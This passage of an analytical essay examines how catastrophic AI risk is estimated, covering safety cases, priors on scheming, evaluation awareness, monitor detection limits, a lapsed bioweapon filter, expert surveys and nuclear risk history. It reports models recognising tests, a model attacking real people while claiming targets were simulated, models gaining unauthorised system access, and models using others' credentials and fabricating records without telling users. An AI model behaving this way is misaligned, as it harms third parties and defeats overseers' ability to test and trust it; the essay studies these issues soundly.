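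The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, without anyone hiding anything. The reviewers also cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million through faulty software in 2012, though that loss is below their own $1 billion threshold. Both cases show that one bad change can do great damage before anyone reacts, but because they were accidents, they don't show that a saboteur would get past oversight.

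The test results supported narrow claims better than broad ones. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show top-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness. DeepMind had not shown that the model performed as well as it could, and some of the tests were not fully independent of one another.

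The reviewers chose not to publish likelihood ratios or other numerical scores because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the pieces of evidence too interdependent. The main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise useful because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but the scores were not directly useful.

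DeepMind did not say how confident it was in the case, and the reviewers did not calculate a confidence figure for it. Under Assurance 2.0, such a figure means little until the logic is sound and the developer has dealt with the defeaters. DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself but had not estimated the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable.

The reviewers deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias. They also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. Bloomfield helped invent the method they applied, and some of their complaints are about departures from its format. For instance, they objected to DeepMind's either-or argument, which is valid if severe harm requires both abilities. The missing definitions and the gap between tests and real use are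 more serious, because they would weaken the case under any method. The reviewers praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit and said the gaps reflected the state of the field.

### Does the answer depend on where you start?

DeepMind's approach avoids estimating how likely the model is to have bad aims. Calculating the probability that a model is scheming requires such an estimate, called a prior, before looking at the tests, and people disagree widely about it. One objection to any figure for scheming is therefore that it mostly reflects its author's prior.

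The objection can be tested with invented numbers. One assessor initially puts the chance that a model is scheming at 1%, and another puts it at 30%. Both then see the model pass a test that an honest model always passes.

| Chance that a scheming model passes | Assessor who started at 1% | Assessor who started at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 18% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.43% |

Better evidence lowers both assessors' estimates of the risk of scheming, but the second assessor's odds remain about 42 times the first's because the evidence multiplies both by the same factor. The evidence can still settle the decision if, for example, the developer will accept a 1% risk of scheming. The assessors then disagree after the weak test about whether the risk is acceptable, but agree after the strong test that it is.

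So the objection holds for weak evidence but only partly for strong evidence. Strong evidence about scheming is hard to get, however, because a scheming model that recognises tests may pass nearly all of them. The strength of evidence needed also depends on the risk limit. To get below one in a million, the assessor who started at 30% would need evidence more than 400,000 times as likely from an honest model as from a scheming one. To report this honestly, assessors would give the result for several starting probabilities, or publish the likelihood ratio so readers can apply it to their own.

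### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even if everyone agrees on the inputs, the argument that uses them may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of catastrophe holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The total probability also includes the case where it is not:

P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed)

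Suppose that a developer calculates a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, that its argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that the chance of catastrophe would then be 1 in 100. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the developer's figure. Doubt about the argument sets a floor under the risk. If the developer refined its calculation until the answer was one in a billion, the total would fall by only about 1%.

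Ord and colleagues collected error rates to show that such doubts are realistic. Biomedical journals retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Hospital staff got the dose wrong in roughly 1% to 2% of cases. These rates make a 1% doubt plausible but don't measure it, because none of them comes from AI safety cases and a rounding error rarely overturns a conclusion.

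The other number, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, is even harder to estimate, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If that chance were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the total in the example would be only about two in a million. A developer therefore can't use the formula to determine the risk, but can use it to see which guesses a very low figure depends on.

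It also shows how far confidence in a safety case can differ from the probability of safety. With 60% confidence in the ten-claim case above, there is a 40% chance that at least one claim is false. If having a false claim led to catastrophe 1 time in 100, the risk would be at least 0.4%, which is far below 40% but far above one in a million.

Doubt about an argument matters most when the calculated risk is very small, because a figure of one in a million has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. For a risk near 50%, the same doubt could just as well mean that the risk is lower than calculated. Ord and colleagues say that further work can still bring the risk down, even though every argument might be wrong, because a second, independent argument helps. If it also has a 1% chance of being wrong, both are wrong only once in 10,000 times, and the total in the example falls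 to about two in a million. But if the second argument is wrong in half the cases where the first is, the total is still about 1 in 20,000.

Ord and colleagues separate an argument into its theory, its model of the situation and its calculations to find where it might fail. In DeepMind's safety case, the theory is that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. The model is that the test tasks represent real work inside the company, and the calculations are the scores on those tasks. The external reviewers found few faults with the scores but many with the theory and the model, and rerunning the tests more precisely would not fix those.

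### The case against numerical confidence

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two NASA researchers, made the best-known criticism of this kind of calculation in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), which they followed with an article of the same title in 2017. They reviewed the methods that other researchers had proposed and knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers used them. The methods' inventors had seldom run controlled experiments or compared their results with the historical record. Most had only presented an example in which the answer looked plausible.

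A plausible example proves little, because a bad method can also give sensible answers some of the time. Graydon and Holloway showed that the proposed methods can give implausible answers too. Suppose, for example, that an assessor averages the confidence in ten claims. Nine are at 99%, and the tenth, that the emergency shutdown works, is at 0% because it is known to be false. The average is still 89%, which is high for a system that can't be shut down in an emergency. Multiplying the confidences avoids this mistake by giving zero, but it penalises detailed arguments.

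Some engineers share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of numerical methods, one had a positive view, and five had no clear opinion. Some doubted that anyone could reduce the evidence for a claim to a single number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them. The sample is too small to show what the profession thinks, but numerical confidence is not an established practice that AI companies could adopt.

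Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* (2022), reply that their method is safer because assessors calculate confidence only after judging the argument sound, and calculate it conservatively. The soundness check would catch the missing shutdown, since a case with a false claim would never reach the calculation, but it doesn't answer the complaint about evidence. Barrett and colleagues illustrated the method with a made-up fragment and assumed probabilities, so their study doesn't test whether the method produces accurate figures.

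Barrett and colleagues suggest having several language models play the experts who estimate the probabilities, partly because others could then repeat the process, although repeatable estimates can still be wrong.

A more modest defence is that developers can use the numbers to compare parts of a case. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute values mean little and that people should use them only for comparison. In the cyberattack example, raising confidence in detection from 60% to 90% would raise the product from 20% to 30%, while making the safety-case update certain would raise it only to 22%. A developer would therefore do better to work on detection first. That conclusion would hold even if the confidence in the side-claims were badly wrong, because the side-claims affect both results equally, but it would not hold if the 60% were badly wrong.

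### Judging a case without a percentage

A safety case doesn't need a number to be useful. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as defensible arguments. A developer can defend its argument against criticism without calculating how likely it is to be right.

The reviewers of DeepMind's case used five verbal grades for its evidence: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. These grades have some of the same problems as "low" and "very low", since nobody has defined how strong "moderate" is. But the reviewers attached each grade to a specific claim and explained it, so DeepMind could dispute a "weak" grade by producing a test that better resembled real use.

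*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes assessing whether decision-makers understand the safety case. The researchers worry that executives under time pressure will approve cases they do not understand, particularly if an AI wrote them. Each decision-maker would have to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The researchers worked through the method for a fictional robotics company and devised tests of understanding, but they haven't yet given the tests to anyone. An executive could understand a bad argument, so assessing understanding can only supplement a check of the argument itself.

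OpenAI's guidelines require a written dissent to each safety case for a training run, according to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone other than the team that wrote the case must look for holes in it and independently assess the risk, and the team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Everyone involved works for OpenAI, so they may share its blind spots and its interest in continuing, but any one of the leaders can stop the run, however confident the others are.

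## Which inputs can be observed, and which are guesses?

Scoring scales, risk models and safety cases all combine observations with guesses. An assessor can count how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but can only estimate how many people would die in a kind of disaster that has never happened. The table ranks the usual inputs from easiest to hardest to observe.

| Input | What assessors can observe | What they have to assume |
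|---|---|---|
| Test scores and refusal rates | The results themselves | The model behaves the same way in real use |
| Safeguard coverage | Whether the safeguard runs on each known route to the model | Nobody has overlooked a route |
| Number of attackers | The attackers somebody caught | How many went unnoticed |
| Real-world uplift (how much more harm people can do with AI) | Trials with volunteers, past cases of misuse | What attackers would have managed without AI |
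| Hidden goals | Behaviour, written reasoning, partial readings of the model's internals | A model with bad aims would give itself away |
| Harm from an unprecedented event | Smaller or loosely similar events | Almost everything |

The inputs at the bottom often dominate the result because their plausible ranges are so wide. For example, an estimate of the annual risk of a catastrophe might multiply the number of attempts (5 to 50) by the share that gets past a filter (0.8% to 1.2%) and the chance that a successful attempt leads to mass deaths (1 in a million to 1 in 100). The lowest values give 1 in 25 million and the highest give about 1 in 170, a 150,000-fold range. Measuring the filter perfectly would narrow that range only to 100,000-fold, while knowing the last factor exactly would narrow it to 15-fold.

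Attackers are hard to count because we only know about the ones who get caught. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse* (2026). If Anthropic catches half of such cases, there were ten, but if it catches one in fifty, there were 250. Only one of the misuse cases Anthropic described involved its most capable models, and in that case someone had used a larger model to train a smaller one. This may be because fewer people can use those models, because their safeguards work, or because Anthropic missed some cases.

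Uplift is even harder to observe, because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without AI. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) assesses it by the speed, scale and depth of an attacker's operations. Investigators can see what the attacker did with Claude, but they have to guess what the same person would have done without AI.

### Failures that have not happened yet

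Even the directly observable inputs are less certain than they look when the failures in question are rare. Testers who run a model 10,000 times without a failure have not shown that it never fails. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians look for the rate at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

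(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would still allow 300 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need three million tests without a failure.

The 95% means that if the failure rate were above 3 in 10,000, fewer than 5% of such test runs would have no failures. To calculate the probability that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, we also need a starting estimate of that probability, as we do for scheming.

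The rule also needs independent tests that resemble real use. If 10,000 tests are rewordings of 100 scenarios, and the model reacts to a scenario the same way however testers word it, they have effectively run 100 tests and the bound is 3%. Deliberate misuse doesn't fit the rule well, because an attacker keeps looking for a request that works instead of choosing one at random.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes searching for rare failures with "auditor agents", AI systems with large computing budgets that keep changing a model's tasks and surroundings to see whether it misbehaves. They have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacements for lost records without telling the user. This kind of search can find failures that random tests would miss. But if an auditor finds nothing, the 3/n bound on the failure rate doesn't apply, because the auditor didn't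 choose its tests at random.

### Tests that the model recognises

When a model suspects it is being tested, that undermines the condition that tests resemble use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

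The 96% shows that testers can't assume the model takes a test for ordinary work. It doesn't show that the model concluded it was in a test or acted differently as a result. Whether the model can tell tests from real use also depends on how often the same thought occurs to it in real use. If that rate were 90%, the thought would hardly distinguish the two, but if it were 2%, the model could usually tell them apart.

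In the worst case, a model would suspect a test in 96% of trials, behave well whenever it did, and never suspect one in real use. Only 400 of 10,000 failure-free tests would then be informative. The upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 400, or from 300 to 7,500 failures per million uses.

Anthropic has published a lower figure for the same model, 43%, on a different measure. This is the share of test transcripts in which a judge found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls Anthropic's wording confusing and objects that the company barely estimates the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate,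 readers can't correct a safety score for this effect.

The correction could be upward or downward. OpenAI studied models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) and was surprised to find that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests still helped to rank them. A ranking is enough to choose the safer of two models, but an estimate of catastrophic risk needs the actual rate.

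A model may also behave badly while reasoning that its surroundings aren't real. During a cybersecurity test at the UK institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software or suppliers they trust) on real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

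Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss bad test results as artificial while still accepting the good ones.

Developers are trying to make tests more realistic. Kumari reports that Anthropic builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has different models continue them from the same point. When the task involves tools, another model must simulate the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the setting is artificial. Newer models may also detect artificial settings that earlier models did not.

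### When finding nothing counts as evidence

A clean record is evidence of safety only if testers could have noticed a failure. If they notice a share d of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests becomes 3/(n × d). Ten thousand clean tests then bound the rate at 6 in 10,000 if testers notice half the failures, and at 3 in 1,000 if they notice a tenth. If they notice none, no number of clean tests gives a bound.

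The reasoning is circular when the main evidence that detection works is that it has found nothing serious. Anthropic's Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is in effect a claim that d is high.

Developers can partly avoid this circularity by measuring detection on failures they already know about. AISI did this for a monitor that looks for models cheating in its tests, running it on cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how much it missed. AISI still treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. The check works for cheating that people can recognise, but it can't include examples that everyone has missed.

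Safeguards also make the record harder to interpret. When a filter blocks an action, the developer doesn't learn what the model would have done next, as OpenAI acknowledges. Developers also monitor only part of their internal use, so a log without incidents is no evidence about the rest.

Tools for monitoring AI systems are immature. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new, and their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. The US standards institute NIST found that organisations' logs are scattered across different systems and that monitoring tools lack widely accepted standards, as reported in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*.

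### Safeguards that were not running

Anthropic was wrong for eleven months about whether one of its own safeguards was switched on, which a developer should be able to find out. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so messages that should have been flagged never reached a reviewer. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

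After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises that deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations with potentially dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

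That conclusion depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Staff cannot learn that number by reading only the conversations it flagged, but they could estimate it by reading a random sample of the others. Even if 30,000 randomly chosen exchanges all proved harmless, the rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000 by the 3/n rule, or about 13,300 harmful exchanges among the 133 million.

The gap changed two ratings. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Anthropic raised its current assessment of chemical and biological risk from very low to low but not negligible. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that this applies to the category for non-novel weapons. Anthropic also corrected its February assessment, which had overlooked the feedback platforms, from "very low" to low.

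A good test score for the filter would not have revealed the problem, because the filter failed to run on some of the traffic. For illustration, take a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests but doesn't run on 5% of them. The share that gets through is

5% + 95% × 1% ≈ 6%

which is six times what the test score suggests. The share would be higher still if attackers looked for the unfiltered route.

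Anthropic's monitoring missed a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they used included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, then contained it within 90 minutes.

Test environments have had similar gaps. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfigured third-party test environment let the models reach the internet, and Anthropic had deliberately removed the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic did not notice at the time and found the incidents only in a large review of past tests, prompted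 by events at OpenAI. He cites this as evidence against Anthropic's argument that it would notice serious misbehaviour in its logs.

In the UK institute's incident, by contrast, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). That rate comes from a hacking exercise without cyber safeguards, so it can't be applied to ordinary use.

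Disclosures of such incidents helped raise Anthropic's misalignment rating. According to The Next Web, Mythos 5's review of the draft described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. As with the weapons rating, Anthropic had not measured an increase in harm. Finding the filter gap also led it to think other, similar problems were more likely.

### Asking people instead of measuring

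When developers can't measure an input, they often ask people to estimate it. Measurements can also stop being useful. Models now score so well on Anthropic's clearest tests for automated AI research that the tests no longer detect improvement. ai.rud.is links this to the company's lower confidence in its risk rating for automated AI research. Anthropic says Claude has made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

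Staff know what they use AI for, but they can't observe how long the same work would have taken without it. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR in which AI tools slowed software development, contrary to expectations. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so the trial is poor evidence about current speeds. But it shows that people can misjudge even whether a tool helps, which is a reason for caution about staff surveys. METR has also criticised the staff survey Anthropic used.

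Expert judgement is more useful when later measurements can correct it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) used 25 expert interviews, published research and internal analysis to assess how AI systems might become harder to oversee. The UK institute then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, as the earlier paper forecast, but some faster than anticipated. There are no such measurements to correct an expert's estimate of how likely a model is to have a hidden goal, or how many people an engineered pandemic would kill.

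### The evaluability gap

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, argue that organisations concentrate on an AI system's properties and neglect whether they have enough evidence to make decisions about it. They write about business uses of AI in general, including whether a system is worth its cost, but the argument applies to catastrophic risk too. For a decision D and evidence E, an organisation should act only if

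Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

where Conf is its confidence that the evidence justifies the decision, and τ is a threshold that it sets in advance. The threshold should be higher where a mistake would do more damage. If confidence falls short, there is an "evaluability gap", and the organisation should collect more evidence, add protections or postpone the decision.

For example, suppose two hospitals use the same diagnostic AI and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout, records when doctors overrule it and keeps data that outsiders can check. The other has only the accuracy figure, so only the first can defend a confident decision to use the system. Similarly, two AI developers might both report no serious incidents when only one has tested whether its monitors would detect them.

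Srivastava and Sah list six properties that the evidence needs. The examples in the last column apply them to catastrophic risk.

| Property | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Can anyone see the relevant outcome? | Anthropic's logging was off along with its filters |
| Attributability | Did the AI cause it? | Nobody knows what an attacker would have done without AI |
| Intervenability | Can someone change the system to test causes and fix failures? | Testers can remove a safeguard to see what it was preventing |
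| Verifiability | Can an independent party check the evidence? | Outsiders can't read redacted incidents |
| Calibration | Are claims made with 90% confidence right 90% of the time? | There are no past AI catastrophes to check against |
| Temporal validity | Does the evidence still apply? | A test that convinced an older model may not convince a new one |

A weakness in one property limits how much the others can help. For instance, if nobody recorded the logs in a filter gap, better statistics can't replace them. Srivastava and Sah consider calibration and temporal validity the most neglected properties. Evidence goes out of date as models, users and surroundings change, so they want the timing of reassessments to depend on how fast these change rather than on a fixed schedule.

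The framework helps an assessor find missing evidence, but it doesn't yield a confidence figure. Srivastava and Sah leave open how the six properties combine and call their confidence score a conceptual construct. In their illustrative formula for ageing evidence, confidence decays exponentially towards zero. Elsewhere they say confidence returns to its level before any evidence, which matches the formula only if that level is zero.

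Developers could replace several of the guesses with measurements. A developer could send test requests down every route to a model and confirm that the filter stops them, which would probably have exposed Anthropic's gap much sooner. It could read random samples of the traffic its monitors did not flag, and plant known failures to see how many the monitors catch. It could also compare a model's behaviour when it does and does not suspect a test, and run randomised trials to check staff's impressions of their own speed.

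Hidden goals would still be hard to rule out, because a model might hide them from the new measurements too. No test of a model can measure the harm from an unprecedented event either. In the filter example at the start, even if we knew the number of attempts and the filter's failure rate exactly, the risk estimate would still span a 10,000-fold range, entirely because we don't know how likely a successful attempt is to lead to mass deaths.

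## How accurate are such estimates, and should decisions rest on them?

There are no past AI catastrophes to check forecasts against, so one way to test the estimates is to see whether different people give similar ones. If two estimates of the same risk differ by a factor of 100, at least one is wrong by a factor of 10 or more. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, since people who have read the same arguments can all be wrong together.

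### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks, ranging from discrimination to weapons. The lead researchers work at MIT and the University of Queensland. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the other answers and the reasons for them, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

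For each risk they rated, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments add no new protections against AI risks, and once on the assumption that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Without new protections, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With them, it stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

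| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new protections | 95% interval for the average | Chance with pragmatic protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

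Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply over the chance of catastrophe. The intervals show how precisely the study measured the panel's average, but they can also be used to estimate roughly how much the experts disagreed. With about 120 experts rating dangerous capabilities, the width of that interval implies a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points around an average of 21.5%. Nobody can answer below zero, so the answers must be very lopsided. For example, if three quarters of the panel said 7% and one quarter said 65%, the average and spread would be about the same, though nobody would have given an answer close to 21.5%.

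Estimates also depend on how catastrophe is defined. The scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts more than a million deaths as catastrophic, but also a financial loss of $100 billion, a power cut across multiple countries or a "total surveillance state". Treating a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion values a life at $100,000. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after six people tested the survey, partly because some AI-related risks already cost more than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. One expert could answer 20% with a very expensive wave of cybercrime in mind and another could answer 20% with a pandemic in mind, and the average wouldn't show the difference.

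The risks also can't be combined as if they were independent, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%. Taken at face value, the panel's answers imply only that the chance of one or more catastrophes is at least 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high overall probability and say that their figures summarise belief, not real-world frequencies.

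The panel may also have been more worried than most experts, because some members nominated themselves and only 20% of the 826 people invited through the two channels the researchers could track completed the survey. Experts rated only risks in their own fields, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. But specialists know things about their fields that a broader sample would not.

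### Forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes an earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and tried to bring its 169 participants to agreement through debate. The participants were either experts on particular dangers or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to two years. They could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

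| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

In this tournament, a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths. According to Saeri and colleagues, participants put the chance of AI causing one by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The Delphi panel's figures were far higher, but they were for a much broader definition of catastrophe.

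The wording of a question can matter even more than the definition. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in…") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. Wording probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but the institute had not tested them. The two groups also differed in their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, as well as in their skills. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

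By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
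| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on these four questions, but the questions are not independent tests, because the same rapid improvement in language models determined the outcome of all four. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

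Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat members of the public, but they did not beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but not enough to beat the trend formula.

An earlier, similar contest also gave reason for caution about AI forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks by the widest margins. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

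The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so these results don't settle who is right about catastrophe. Foreseeing the Olympiad result shows some understanding of how fast AI improves, but the chance of catastrophe also depends on how people use AI, which safeguards work and what goals the systems pursue.

### Nuclear reactors

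Nuclear engineers also once had to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened. One early estimate was 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor per year. The NRC's *WASH-1400* (2016), a history by the US nuclear regulator, misprinted this figure as 10⁻⁶, which is ten billion times as high. According to the regulator's correction, a reactor with the original rate might run for 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident.

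The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975, used fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a core melt at American commercial plants at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The federal government was using the study as proof that reactors were safe when the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged it in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis then praised the method but, by the NRC's account, called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the summary for "soothing tones" that ignored the uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary, agreed that the peer review had been inadequate and cautioned against uncritical use of the study's absolute risk values.

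Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important routes to a meltdown, and both played a part. The accident restored the study's credibility, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, though it supported the study's account of how accidents happen more than its estimate of how often they happen.

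The frequency is harder to judge. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five accidents with core damage in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count once or three times. That is one in every 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years, or 4 to 10 times the rate in WASH-1400. If the WASH-1400 rate had applied everywhere, the chance of three or more separate accidents would have been at most 4%. But only Three Mile Island was in the United States, and the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design outside the scope of WASH-1400, so the record is stronger evidence against applying the WASH-1400 rate worldwide than against WASH-1400 itself.

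Estimates of large releases of radioactivity were less accurate. At a calculated rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, about 0.1 such releases should have occurred worldwide. Two to four had occurred, again depending on how one counts Fukushima, where a single tsunami defeated the safeguards of three reactors at once. Engineers who treat failures as independent can miss this kind of accident.

The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that plant owners' later calculations were too optimistic because they counted only damage to the reactor core and left out the spent fuel stored in pools. A long run of quiet years is also weak evidence about average harm if most of the harm comes from one accident in a generation. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) found that accidents and incidents had become less frequent since the 1970s but that a few extreme events still dominated the losses.

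Experience with nuclear power supports Murray and colleagues' argument that a risk model can find weak points even if its estimate of total risk is unreliable. But AI risk is harder to model. Engineers know the physics of a reactor, have failure records for its pumps and valves, and can study the same plant for decades. AI developers replace their models every few months, attackers adapt to the safeguards, and an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. AI risk estimates may therefore not improve as nuclear ones did.

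### The space shuttle

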